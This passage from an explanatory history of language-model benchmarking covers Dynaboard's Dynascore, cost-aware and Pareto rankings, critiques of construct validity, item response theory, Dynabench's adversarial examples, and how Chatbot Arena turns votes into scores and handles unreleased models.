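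Usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, support the claim that users' needs differ. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps there commonly use several models at once. *State of AI* (2026), a later study of the same marketplace, reports that businesses with critical tasks pay high prices while hobbyists favor cheaper models. The second finding also shows that many customers will pay high prices for quality, so a ranking by ability alone may be a reasonable guide for them.

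### Dynaboard and the Dynascore

Facebook's AI researchers put the proposal into practice in May 2021 with Dynaboard, an addition to Dynabench, their platform for collecting harder test examples. Ethayarajh helped design it and was a lead author on the paper *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). Teams uploaded the model itself, and the platform ran every model on identical virtual hardware.

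It measured performance (usually a form of accuracy), examples processed per second, memory use, fairness and robustness. To test fairness, a program changed the gender of words in the test examples, or replaced names with ones more common in another ethnic group, and checked whether the model's answers stayed the same. The robustness test made the same check after adding typing errors to the examples or paraphrasing them.

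To combine these measures, Ma and colleagues needed to convert gigabytes and examples per second into points of performance. They borrowed the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good that a consumer would give up for one more unit of another and be equally satisfied. For memory, the calculation works as follows:

1. Replace memory used with memory saved, out of a maximum of 16 GB, so that more is better.
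2. List the models in order of performance. For each pair of neighbours, divide the difference in memory saved by the difference in performance, and ignore any minus sign.
3. Average the results. This is the average marginal rate of substitution (AMRS), in gigabytes per point.
4. Divide each model's memory saved by this rate to convert it into points.

If the rate is 0.5 GB per point, for example, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. After the same conversion for every other measure M, the Dynascore is a weighted sum:

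Dynascore(m) = Σ w_M × M(m) ÷ AMRS(M)

Performance needs no conversion and gets a default weight of one half. The other four measures get one eighth each. Ma and colleagues rejected equal weights because such weights would favour useless models, such as a program that always gives the most common answer and so needs almost no memory.

Users can change the weights to see how the ranking changes. For judging whether a text is positive or negative, the top three models under the default weights were DeBERTa, RoBERTa and T5. When Ma and colleagues divided the weight among accuracy, speed and memory, a much simpler model called FastText replaced T5 in third place. FastText scored 53.3 to T5's 73.2, but it processed 32.5 examples per second to T5's 7.1 and used 1.7 GB of memory to T5's 9.1.

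The default exchange rates, however, come from the models on the leaderboard. Ma and colleagues had no data on users' preferences, so they assumed that users would be equally satisfied with the trade-offs these models represented. They describe the rates as a starting point for users to adjust.

Ma and colleagues' own figures for natural language inference, the task in SNLI and MNLI, show how unreliable the method can be. T5 and a compact model called ALBERT differed by only 0.13 points in performance but by 8.44 GB in memory, or 65 GB per point. The other five pairs of neighbouring models average 1.4 GB per point, but this near-tie raises the average for all six pairs to about 12. At that rate and with the default weights, saving all 16 GB counts only as much as a third of a point of performance. Ma and colleagues ignored performance gaps only if they were below 0.0001, though they conceded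 that many test sets are too small for even a 0.1-point gap to be meaningful.

The default Dynascore therefore changed very little. Across the four tasks, it ranked 29 entries in the same order as performance alone, except for two swaps between neighbours. Facebook AI's announcement, *Dynaboard* (2021), presented it as a hopeful sign that DeBERTa stayed on top when the other measures were included. This is weak evidence, because a large saving in memory can barely change the score under this formula. The adjustable weights were the more useful part of the design.

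### Choosing weights and checking costs

Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022), in *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, applied the Dynascore to search systems, and their results show that whoever sets the default weights can decide the winner. With half the weight on accuracy and a quarter each on cost and delay, versions of ColBERTv2, an accurate but demanding system, won. When cost and delay counted for much more than accuracy, a lighter system, BT-SPLADE-L, was generally best.

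Santhanam and colleagues also suggest setting a maximum cost or delay and ranking the systems within that limit by accuracy. A limit is easier to justify than a weight if it is physical, such as the memory of a phone.

Another option is to show the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on every measure and better on one. The frontier requires no weights, but it may not produce a single winner. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that with many measures and few systems, every system may end up on the frontier, and that a team can put its system there by improving just one measure. All three invented message-sorting models are on the frontier for accuracy, size and delay, so the phone developer would still have to choose among them.

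The frontier is more useful when some models cost more without performing much better. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and found that the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one. On a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. This is good evidence for Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument, since a ranking by accuracy would hide the difference in cost. Some newer leaderboards do show costs. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates models on how well they play games, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a rating of 424 at about 28 cents per turn, and Gemini 4 Argon second, with 361 at about 7 cents.

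Published costs and delays can be hard to compare, though. Santhanam and colleagues found that one paper reported a delay of 220 milliseconds for a search model and another reported 691 milliseconds for the same model. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the costs on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard from its logs, using one standard set of prices. The typical published figure was right, but one was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software had counted stored text twice. Others were five times higher than the recalculated figure because they used old prices. Dynaboard avoided such problems by running every model itself, but a company that sells access to a secret model is unlikely to hand it over to be run this way.

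Even with correct costs, a buyer may not know whether a more expensive agent is better. On 48 programming tasks, the leading agent cost $171 to run, while another cost $34 but scored 14.6 percentage points lower. Srinivasan and Menzies found that 48 tasks were too few to show statistically that the more expensive agent was better. The test also doesn't show that the two were equally good, so the buyer would need more tests before choosing.

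### Records that become cheap

A defender of accuracy rankings can reply that costs fall. DistilBERT was made from BERT, and a leaderboard that penalised size might have discouraged the work on BERT. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. A result too expensive for most users today may be affordable within a year or two.

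This is a strong defence of accuracy rankings as a guide for research, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose a model now. The best models are also getting more expensive to run, by a factor of three to 18 per year according to Gundlach and colleagues. They found that about half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was associated with higher spending, which recalls the complaint in *Green AI* about "buying" stronger results.

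### Reiter's complaint about the tests

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assumed that practitioners benefit from higher accuracy. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen who studies programs that write text, doubted that leaderboard scores measured anything as useful to practitioners. In a 2022 blog post, *I dont like leaderboards*, he wrote that he had seen "zillions" of papers reporting small gains on leaderboard tasks and that very few were worth reading.

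Some of his objections concerned the data. He said the most common datasets for news summarisation did not contain real news summaries. WeatherGov, a popular collection of weather forecasts, contained text written by a rule-based program, so researchers were training neural networks to imitate a simpler system. Anyone with a practical need would use that system directly.

He also objected to the scoring. Two popular measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a program's text shares with a reference text. Reiter argued that BLEU is only weakly related to usefulness, so a small lead may mean nothing to users. Most leaderboards for text-writing programs did not properly check whether the text was true, which matters most in many applications. Almost all reported average performance, although users in safety-critical work also need a guaranteed minimum. He later argued in *NLG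 Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026) that a medical model is not acceptable if it gives harmful output 0.1% of the time, even if its output is good the other 99.9%.

Reiter suspected that the fixation on leaderboards also distracted researchers from finding out what users want, keeping systems working as the world changes, and testing software properly. He was writing from experience and opinion, and did not measure how common these faults were. He accepted that a well-run shared task, in which entrants cannot see the test data and someone else does the scoring, avoids many of the scientific problems. But hiding the test data does not make it resemble real use, and re-weighting the results, as Dynaboard allows, cannot correct a misleading accuracy score.

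Researchers seldom check whether leaderboard scores predict real benefits. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) cites a survey estimating that only 0.1% of computational linguistics papers evaluate a system's real-world impact. Reiter's 2026 paper describes an experiment in which language models answered health queries well when researchers gave them a written scenario or had another model play the patient. The models did much worse with real people, who often explained the problem in a confused way.

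## 2021: the argument that benchmarks did not measure what they claimed

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. A spelling test has low construct validity as a test of writing, even if it gives a pupil the same score every week. Critics in 2019 and 2020 had mostly asked how researchers reached their scores and what rankings left out. In 2021 several groups asked whether a high score on a benchmark such as GLUE supported the claims people based on it, even if everyone had competed fairly.

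### The museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that a benchmark dataset cannot stand for a general ability such as "language understanding" or "visual understanding", because it is finite and particular people made it from particular material. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to the museum in the Sesame Street book from which they borrowed their title. In the book, the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Its rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

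They contrast these benchmarks with the tests that DARPA sponsored in the 1980s. Speech recognition is a well-defined task, so an organiser can check whether the test resembles it, but language understanding is much harder to define. Schlangen (2020) had already complained in *Targeting the Benchmark* that papers seldom explained why a better score on a dataset was progress, or what it was progress towards.

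A systematic test of understanding would start from a theory of the skills involved and cover each one. SuperGLUE's organisers instead asked other language researchers to propose tasks, and rejected some for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. (Raji and colleagues attribute this process to GLUE.) GLUE and SuperGLUE both covered only English, and both mixed knowledge of the language, which a speaker can reuse on any subject, with knowledge of the world, which has no clear limit.

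ImageNet had similar gaps. In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India, although Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects". Other researchers found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

Averaging makes such scores harder to interpret. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding which mushrooms to eat might need 99% or more. Companies used the averages in publicity anyway. In January 2021 Microsoft called DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result "an important milestone toward general AI".

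A benchmark is not necessarily a poor measure just because its dataset is finite. A driving test is finite too, but it works because examiners know roughly what driving involves and because someone who can do the manoeuvres tested can usually do others. GLUE lacked both advantages. Nobody had listed the skills it should cover, and the HANS experiments had shown that a model could do well on one of its tasks by using a shortcut that fails on simple sentences. Still, a benchmark can rank models correctly without measuring a general ability, as ImageNet apparently did. The argument therefore weakens the claim that machines understand language more than it weakens the claim that BERT was better than its predecessors.

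Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to use benchmarks only for well-defined tasks and to study broad abilities by other means, such as sets of questions aimed at one skill, audits for harm to particular groups, and ablation, in which researchers remove part of a system to see what it contributed. They did not think adding tasks to GLUE would help. Later benchmarks have often had the same weakness. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, which found that more than half either used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure or did not define it. Slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

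### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Samuel Bowman, who had worked on GLUE and SuperGLUE, agreed that benchmarking was "broken" but thought that researchers could repair it. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, set out four criteria:

1. A model that scores well should be reliably good at the task, at least on the kind of text that the benchmark covers.
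2. The answers to the test examples should be correct and unambiguous.
3. The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward models for having them.

They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four.

Bowman and Dahl admitted that they knew of no simple way to check the first criterion, construct validity. At a minimum, they wanted the examples to cover the full range of words and constructions in the chosen kind of text, and to contain no clues that would let a model score near the human level without the intended skill. They asked for competence at a specific task, in a specific variety of language and on specific topics, which is a more modest goal than general understanding. Raji and colleagues also favoured well-defined tasks,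 but Bowman and Dahl thought better datasets could still guide research on fairly general language skills.

The second criterion matters because people can reasonably disagree about the right answer. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have said it does. A model can learn from the training data which answer the labellers usually gave, as BERT could on QQP, and so score higher than people who give their own opinion. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of the examples across several datasets of this kind.

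For the third, they compared a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Each removes a twentieth of the errors. A few thousand test examples can usually detect the first, but Bowman and Dahl estimated that the second requires about a hundred times as many. That may be too high, because scores vary less by chance when they are close to 100%. A standard calculation for two independent samples gives a factor of about 12. Either increase would be expensive, as Bowman and Dahl estimated that a dataset of 500,000 examples, with ten people labelling each, would cost over $1 million.

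Meeting the last criterion was partly a problem of incentives. SuperGLUE required teams to run their models on Winogender, a test of gender bias, before they could see their other results. Most papers left out the Winogender score.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

If benchmarks have low construct validity, the harm is greater when a whole field relies on the same ones. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this reliance with records from Papers With Code, a website that listed machine learning papers and the datasets they used. They calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, for each of 133 tasks:

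G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n × Σⱼ xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the number of times that papers on the task used dataset i, and n is the number of datasets. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n ÷ (n − 1) to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means that papers used all the datasets equally often, and 1 means that they all used the same one. For a task with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, G is 360 ÷ 800, or 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60.

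By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language research, the field that produced GLUE, and even its direction there depended on which statistical model they used. The study is therefore better evidence about machine learning as a whole than about language research.

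To find out who made the datasets, the researchers traced 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets in 26,535 papers. *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (Koch, 2023), a later summary of the work, reports that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses. Papers also used datasets borrowed from other tasks 53% of the time on average, which directly threatens construct validity because the makers had a different task in mind.

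Eight datasets accounted for 72.3% of dataset use in face recognition research. The makers of two popular ones, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, withdrew them because they included people's faces without their consent, but researchers kept using them long afterwards.

Some concentration is necessary, since researchers can compare scores only if they use the same test. Koch also stresses that concentration could lead to overfitting and bias, and that the study did not measure either.

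### Changing the tasks changes the winner

In Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, researchers at Google and DeepMind examined another choice that organisers make, which is the set of tasks to average. One of their examples was Long Range Arena, a benchmark for transformers designed to process long inputs efficiently. Its tasks include classifying text, matching documents, recognising images, and ListOps, in which a model works out nested operations on lists of numbers. In the Path task, the model judges whether a line connects two points in a picture. Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked the models with some of the tasks left out:

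| Tasks in the average | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| All except ListOps | Sparse Transformer | Performer | BigBird |
| All except Path | Transformer | BigBird | Longformer |
| All except text classification | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |

BigBird (not the GLUE entry of the same name) came first overall without winning any single task. The Sparse Transformer won two, document matching and image recognition, but missed the overall top three because it did badly on ListOps. Averaging favours models that do fairly well on every task, but someone who only needs to match documents would do better with the Sparse Transformer.

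Dehghani and colleagues found the same problem in SuperGLUE. There are 70 ways to choose four of its eight tasks, and across those choices, six of about 55 models came first. But "lottery" is a strong word for this, because in a smaller comparison of model designs, three never reached the top five in any of the selections they reported. The choice of tasks may change which good model ranks first, but it seldom gives a poor model a high rank.

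The choice of benchmark tasks may affect research more than it affects any one ranking. Reviewers tend to demand results on established benchmarks, so new methods that don't suit those benchmarks are harder to publish. Seven of GLUE's tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, which suits transformers. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally sensible tasks might have encouraged work on other designs. This is plausible, but they could not test it. They also described extra access to a test set, as in the Baidu case, as "buying more lottery tickets".

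Other choices also affected rankings. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers word their claims, cites studies in which reformatting the prompts, or correcting wrong answers in a popular test, MMLU, changed the order of the models.

### Giving more weight to informative questions

Ordinary accuracy counts every question equally, although a question that every model gets right says nothing about which is best. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, proposed to fix this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the skill of every model and the difficulty of every question together, by finding the values that best explain who answered what correctly. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is:

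p = λᵢ ÷ (1 + e^(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

θ is the model's skill and β is the question's difficulty. The larger the gap between them, the likelier a correct answer. γ is the question's discriminability, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. λ, the feasibility, is a ceiling for questions that even the best model may get wrong because the official answer is faulty.

Rodriguez and colleagues imagine two quiz contestants, Ken with a skill of 4 and Burt with a skill of 2. If γ and λ are both 1, Ken has a 97% chance of correctly answering an easy question with a difficulty of 0.5, and Burt has an 82% chance. On a very hard question with a difficulty of 6.5, their chances are 8% and 1%. A question with a difficulty of 2.5 separates them better, at 82% and 38%. If γ is close to zero, skill hardly affects whether a contestant answers correctly, so the question has little influence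 on anyone's estimated skill. If γ is negative, stronger models do worse on the question, which suggests that its official answer is wrong.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with 161 models and 11,873 questions. They repeatedly drew two separate samples of questions and ranked the models on each. The two rankings agreed more closely under item response theory than under plain accuracy, especially when the samples were small, though they called the overall improvement modest. They also inspected 60 questions by hand. Those with negative discriminability were much more likely to be faulty, although the three people judging them often disagreed.

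Usually only an organiser can apply the method, because it requires every model's answer to every question. The method also cannot correct a test that measures the wrong skill. If the strongest models all use the same shortcut, questions that reward the shortcut will appear informative.

Item response theory is more useful for finding out when a benchmark can no longer separate strong models. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) applied it to 29 datasets and 18 models and found that SNLI and MNLI had reached that point, while others such as HellaSwag had not. A related idea helps cut the cost of testing AI agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that rankings based only on tasks of medium difficulty had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, and never less than 0.87, whereas with randomly chosen tasks the correlation could fall to 0.54.

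### Writing questions to defeat the models

Dynabench, the Facebook platform to which Dynaboard was later added, replaced the fixed test with one that people kept making harder. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe the process, which for judging whether one sentence implies another works roughly as follows:

1. A person sees a passage and a required answer, such as "contradiction", and writes a sentence for which that answer is correct but which may mislead the model.
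2. The platform immediately shows the model's answer.
3. If the model is wrong, other people check that the writer's answer is right.
4. Researchers use the new examples to test models and train stronger ones, and then start another round against a stronger model.

Models that scored over 90% on SNLI and MNLI could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds of this task, where guessing would score about 33%. Across the platform's first four tasks, people had written about 268,000 examples, and the models had failed on 33% to 44% of them, depending on the task. These results show that high scores on older tests had left many weaknesses undetected, although the failure rates do not measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because the writers were trying to trick them.

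Dynabench also helped researchers fix some of the weaknesses. In the project on detecting hate speech, they retrained the model after each of four rounds of attempts to fool it, and the last version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of tests. Because HateCheck's tests did not come from those attempts, the retraining probably did more than correct the model's latest mistakes.

Bowman and Dahl objected to using such data as the main benchmark. They argued that collecting only the questions a model gets wrong removes the skills it has already mastered from the test, and can reward a new model for being different without being better. If two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with no overlap, they are equally accurate. But if the organiser keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second 100%. A developer could exploit this by avoiding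 the first model's training data, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

Kiela and colleagues suggested having people write questions against several models at once. This reduces the problem, but they acknowledged that it offers no guarantee for future models and that the questions might be unnatural. In earlier work on question answering, models trained only on questions written to fool a model became worse at ordinary ones, though training on both kinds avoided this. In the sentiment project, asking people to edit a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than asking them to invent one.

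A changing test also makes it hard to compare this year's score with last year's. Kiela and colleagues recommended testing new models on every past round and on good fixed tests. This is also a sensible answer to Bowman and Dahl, because the fixed tests would still cover skills that earlier models had mastered. But it adds to the expense. An example written to fool a model cost about $1.00 to create and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool.

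### What reformers wanted by the end of 2021

Sebastian Ruder concluded in his overview of the debate, *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, that single metrics, fixed benchmarks and abstract tasks "no longer work as well". The use of fresh test questions had broad support. Dehghani and colleagues wanted "living" benchmarks, whose organisers would keep the test answers hidden and regularly add examples, remove old ones and correct mistakes.

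Most GLUE tasks required a model to choose a label, but people also want programs that write summaries or hold conversations. These open-ended tasks were harder to arrange because they have many good answers, which left Dynabench without a straightforward way to decide when a model had failed. Kiela and colleagues suggested asking a person whether the answer was good enough, but Dehghani and colleagues warned that a different choice of judges can change how the models compare.

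Reformers also wanted fuller reporting. Earlier requests had covered model size, speed and tuning budgets, and Dehghani and colleagues added statistical tests and results on several divisions of the data. There were also calls for fresh questions, open-ended tasks and human judgement. Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, offered all three by letting visitors ask anything they liked and vote on the answers.

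## 2023–2024: how Chatbot Arena ranks models and which complaints it answered

In 2023, researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities formed a collaboration called LMSYS, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena. They had trained a chatbot called Vicuna and started Chatbot Arena to compare it with other open chatbots. But people ask chatbots for poems, travel plans and advice, and it is very hard to write a program that grades the replies.

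LMSYS put several models on a website and let visitors judge them. The first ranking appeared in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) on 3 May 2023, after one week and about 4,700 votes on nine models. Vicuna came first with a rating of 1169, and a model from Stability AI came last with 858. Vicuna was LMSYS's own model, but visitors voted without knowing which model was which, and LMSYS released the votes.

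A year later, the founders explained their reasons more fully in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which sorts tests by where the questions come from and how the answers are marked. Most tests of language models had fixed questions and official answers, which made them cheap to run and repeatable. But the questions tend to end up in the models' training data, and many requests have no official answer. Chatbot Arena uses new questions and human preferences instead. Chiang and colleagues likened the site in spirit to Dynabench, but it doesn't ask visitors to defeat a particular model, so it largely avoids Bowman and Dahl's objection to Dynabench's questions.

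### One battle

Suppose a visitor wants a plan for three days in Lisbon with a toddler. The site handles the request as follows:

1. It draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their replies side by side as "Model A" and "Model B".
2. The visitor reads the replies and can continue the conversation with both models.
3. The visitor votes with one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.
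4. The site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after seeing the names don't count, and the site draws a new pair after every vote.
5. Software discards unsuitable votes, such as those from conversations that mention a model's or company's name.
6. The site recalculates every model's score from the remaining votes.

In the first step, the founders' design was more likely to draw a pair of models if one more vote on it would greatly reduce the uncertainty about which model people preferred. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, choosing pairs uniformly at random needed 54% more votes than this method to estimate the win rates of all pairs with the same precision. For the models' overall scores, it needed only 5% more.

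### From votes to scores

A model's Arena score comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If models i and j have scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the chance that i beats j is:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) ÷ 400))

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 1,000 points to every model would not change the predicted win rates. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, since 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)) is 0.64, with ties counted as half a win for each side. A model with an 11-point lead should win only 51.6%.

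The calculation can also be reversed to get scores from votes. If A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, the best estimate of its lead is 400 × log₁₀(64 ÷ 36), or about 100 points. If B has the same record against C, A should be about 200 points above C and win 76% of their battles, even if the two have never been compared directly. With hundreds of models, no set of scores fits every pair exactly, so the software finds the set that makes the recorded votes most probable.

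The Lisbon vote hardly affects the ranking. If a model with 10,000 votes wins one more battle against an equal opponent, its score rises by about 0.03 points, so it gains a place only if a rival's score was almost the same.

At first LMSYS used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game and gives recent games more influence. That makes sense for people, whose skill changes, but a language model usually stays the same until its maker replaces it, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. LMSYS's December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), announced the change to Bradley–Terry, which made the scores more stable and their margins of error more accurate.

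### When the scores can be trusted

The formula produces scores from almost any set of votes, but those scores are good estimates only if the battles are representative, conditions are stable and the comparisons form a connected network.

The mix of prompts can greatly change the gap between two models' scores. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4 against Meta's Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those are leads of about 585 and 23 points. The samples are small, and GPT-4-Turbo may have favoured a closely related model, but a crowd that mostly asked about films would still have produced a much smaller gap than a crowd of programmers.

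The mix of opponents matters too, since the site shows some pairs much more often than others. The founders corrected for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair. If A meets B ten times as often as it meets C, each vote between A and B counts a tenth as much as a vote between A and C.

Stability was already a problem in 2023. OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4 with another that June, and LMSYS removed the older one from new battles. When LMSYS later counted the two versions' votes separately, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152. Voters may have preferred the older version, but the gap could also have come from changes in the voters or their prompts, or from the older version never having faced the models that arrived after June. LMSYS brought the older version back, and it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes, which supports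 the explanation that voters preferred it.

To see why the network must be connected, suppose voters compare A only with B, and C only with D. Adding 500 points to both A and B wouldn't change any predicted result, so the votes can't show whether A is better than C. Battles between B and C would fix this, but if there were only a few, the comparison between the two groups would depend heavily on them.

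The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of scores can reproduce the results. Chiang and colleagues calculated margins of error with a method that remains valid in such cases, but the score then only summarizes a model's average performance against the others.

### Ranks and rank spreads

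Each score is an estimate, so the site publishes a confidence interval with it. The example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, calculates 95% intervals. If the calculation were repeated on many new samples of votes, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. For a model in evenly matched battles, the margin of error is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

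These were the top four models in the Arena text ranking in November 2026:

| Rank | Provider | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The raw rank orders models by score. Arena defines the rank spread as the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. Anthropic's model, for example, has an interval from 1501 to 1513. Only the two Google models have intervals entirely above this, starting at 1516 and 1517, so the Anthropic model's best possible rank is third. Its worst possible rank places it behind every other model whose interval reaches above 1501.

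The founders' 2024 method reported only the best rank in this range, so the top three models here would all have tied for first. It was unlikely to rank a model too low, but it favoured models with few votes, because their intervals were wider. In the November 2026 table, two models score 1485, one with 43,925 votes and a range of 13–34, the other with 3,995 votes and a range of 9–50. The old method would have ranked the model with fewer votes four places higher. Showing both ends of the range removes this advantage.

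A confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw in the votes. It doesn't allow for unrepresentative voters or prompts.

### The reformers' demands

Chatbot Arena met many of the demands that critics of benchmarks had made by 2021, but some it met only in part or not at all:

| Demand | Who had made it | What Chatbot Arena offered |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Kiela and colleagues; Dehghani and colleagues | Visitors write prompts every day |
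| Open-ended tasks with human judges | Kiela and colleagues | Visitors can ask anything and vote on the replies |
| Tests large enough to separate good models | Bowman and Dahl | Thousands of votes per model, with confidence intervals |
| Rankings for different needs | Ethayarajh and Jurafsky | Separate rankings for coding, creative writing and other categories |
| Cost and speed | Ethayarajh and Jurafsky | Neither entered the score; the site now lists prices |
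| Equal training data | Linzen | Nothing |
| Tests for social bias | Bowman and Dahl | Nothing; the founders admitted that they had overlooked safety |

The site's clearest advantage over GLUE is its fresh questions, and it also has no answer key to leak. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, says that around 70% of each month's prompts are fresh and concludes that no model can prepare for them. That conclusion is too strong, because about 30% of the prompts are not fresh by the company's own figure, and a model could also learn what visitors typically ask.

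The site does less for users who care about cost. Voters use the models for free, so they lose nothing by preferring an expensive one. In the November 2026 table, Google's second-placed model costs $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $10 per million of output. An Anthropic model three places lower costs five times as much for both. Buyers can now see these prices, but they don't affect the ranking.

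Chatbot Arena also partly avoids the problem of construct validity, because a vote measures preference directly. The problem returns when people treat the winner as the best model for every purpose. In slides for a 2024 conference, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". This is a much larger claim than saying that visitors preferred one reply to another.

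### How the site became a reference

By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. In March, Anthropic's Claude took first place from OpenAI's GPT-4. The Peak's *Benchmarks are the latest frontier of AI hype* reported the change and a total of more than 477,000 votes. Two months later, Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, called the site the "most in-vogue" tool for evaluating language models. In July, the journalist Benj Edwards, quoted by Willison (2024), wrote that it was a better way to judge new models than benchmarks, which he said did not convey what using a model was like.

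By December 2024, Chatbot Arena had two million votes and more than 170 models, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2024) reposted in *A New Service Ranks AI Systems By Forcing Their Bots To Compete*. Two Berkeley doctoral students, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, led the project without pay. Joseph Spisak, a product director at Meta, told the Journal that "everyone is striving to be at the top of this leaderboard". The Journal reported that technology executives followed the leaderboard as Wall Street traders follow the markets, because even a perceived lead could attract customers and staff.

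Companies also publicized their results. In October 2024 a model from the Chinese company 01.AI entered the ranking in sixth place, and its chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, announced that it had passed the original version of GPT-4o. In November an experimental Google model tied with OpenAI for first place. OpenAI moved ahead a few days later with an updated model, but Google soon caught up with another, and a Google executive celebrated with three popcorn emojis.

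Investors and technology companies helped pay for the site. The founders' paper lists the venture capital firm a16z as a sponsor, and Google and Microsoft among the other supporters. LMSYS said these gifts of money and computing credits came without conditions. By 22 November 2026, the text ranking alone covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

### The March 2024 policy on unreleased models

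On 1 March 2024, LMSYS published a policy that covered models not yet available to the public. A provider (the company, laboratory or university that submits a model) could have visitors test such a model under a code name, which is called private testing. This description is based on a version last updated on 31 May 2024 (LMSYS, 2024), so some details may be newer than March.

LMSYS would add an unreleased model to battles and keep it there until its score was stable or the provider withdrew it. LMSYS would then send the provider the score and up to 20% of the votes, and remove the model. If the provider released the model during the test, LMSYS would immediately treat it as a public model.

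The public leaderboard listed only models that outsiders could download or use through an online service. A listed model had to stay on the site for at least two weeks. LMSYS promised to publish 20% of its voting data from time to time, with unlisted models marked "anonymous". It held back the rest to reduce the risk that companies would overfit to the site. It admitted that its choice of models to add was "rather ad-hoc".

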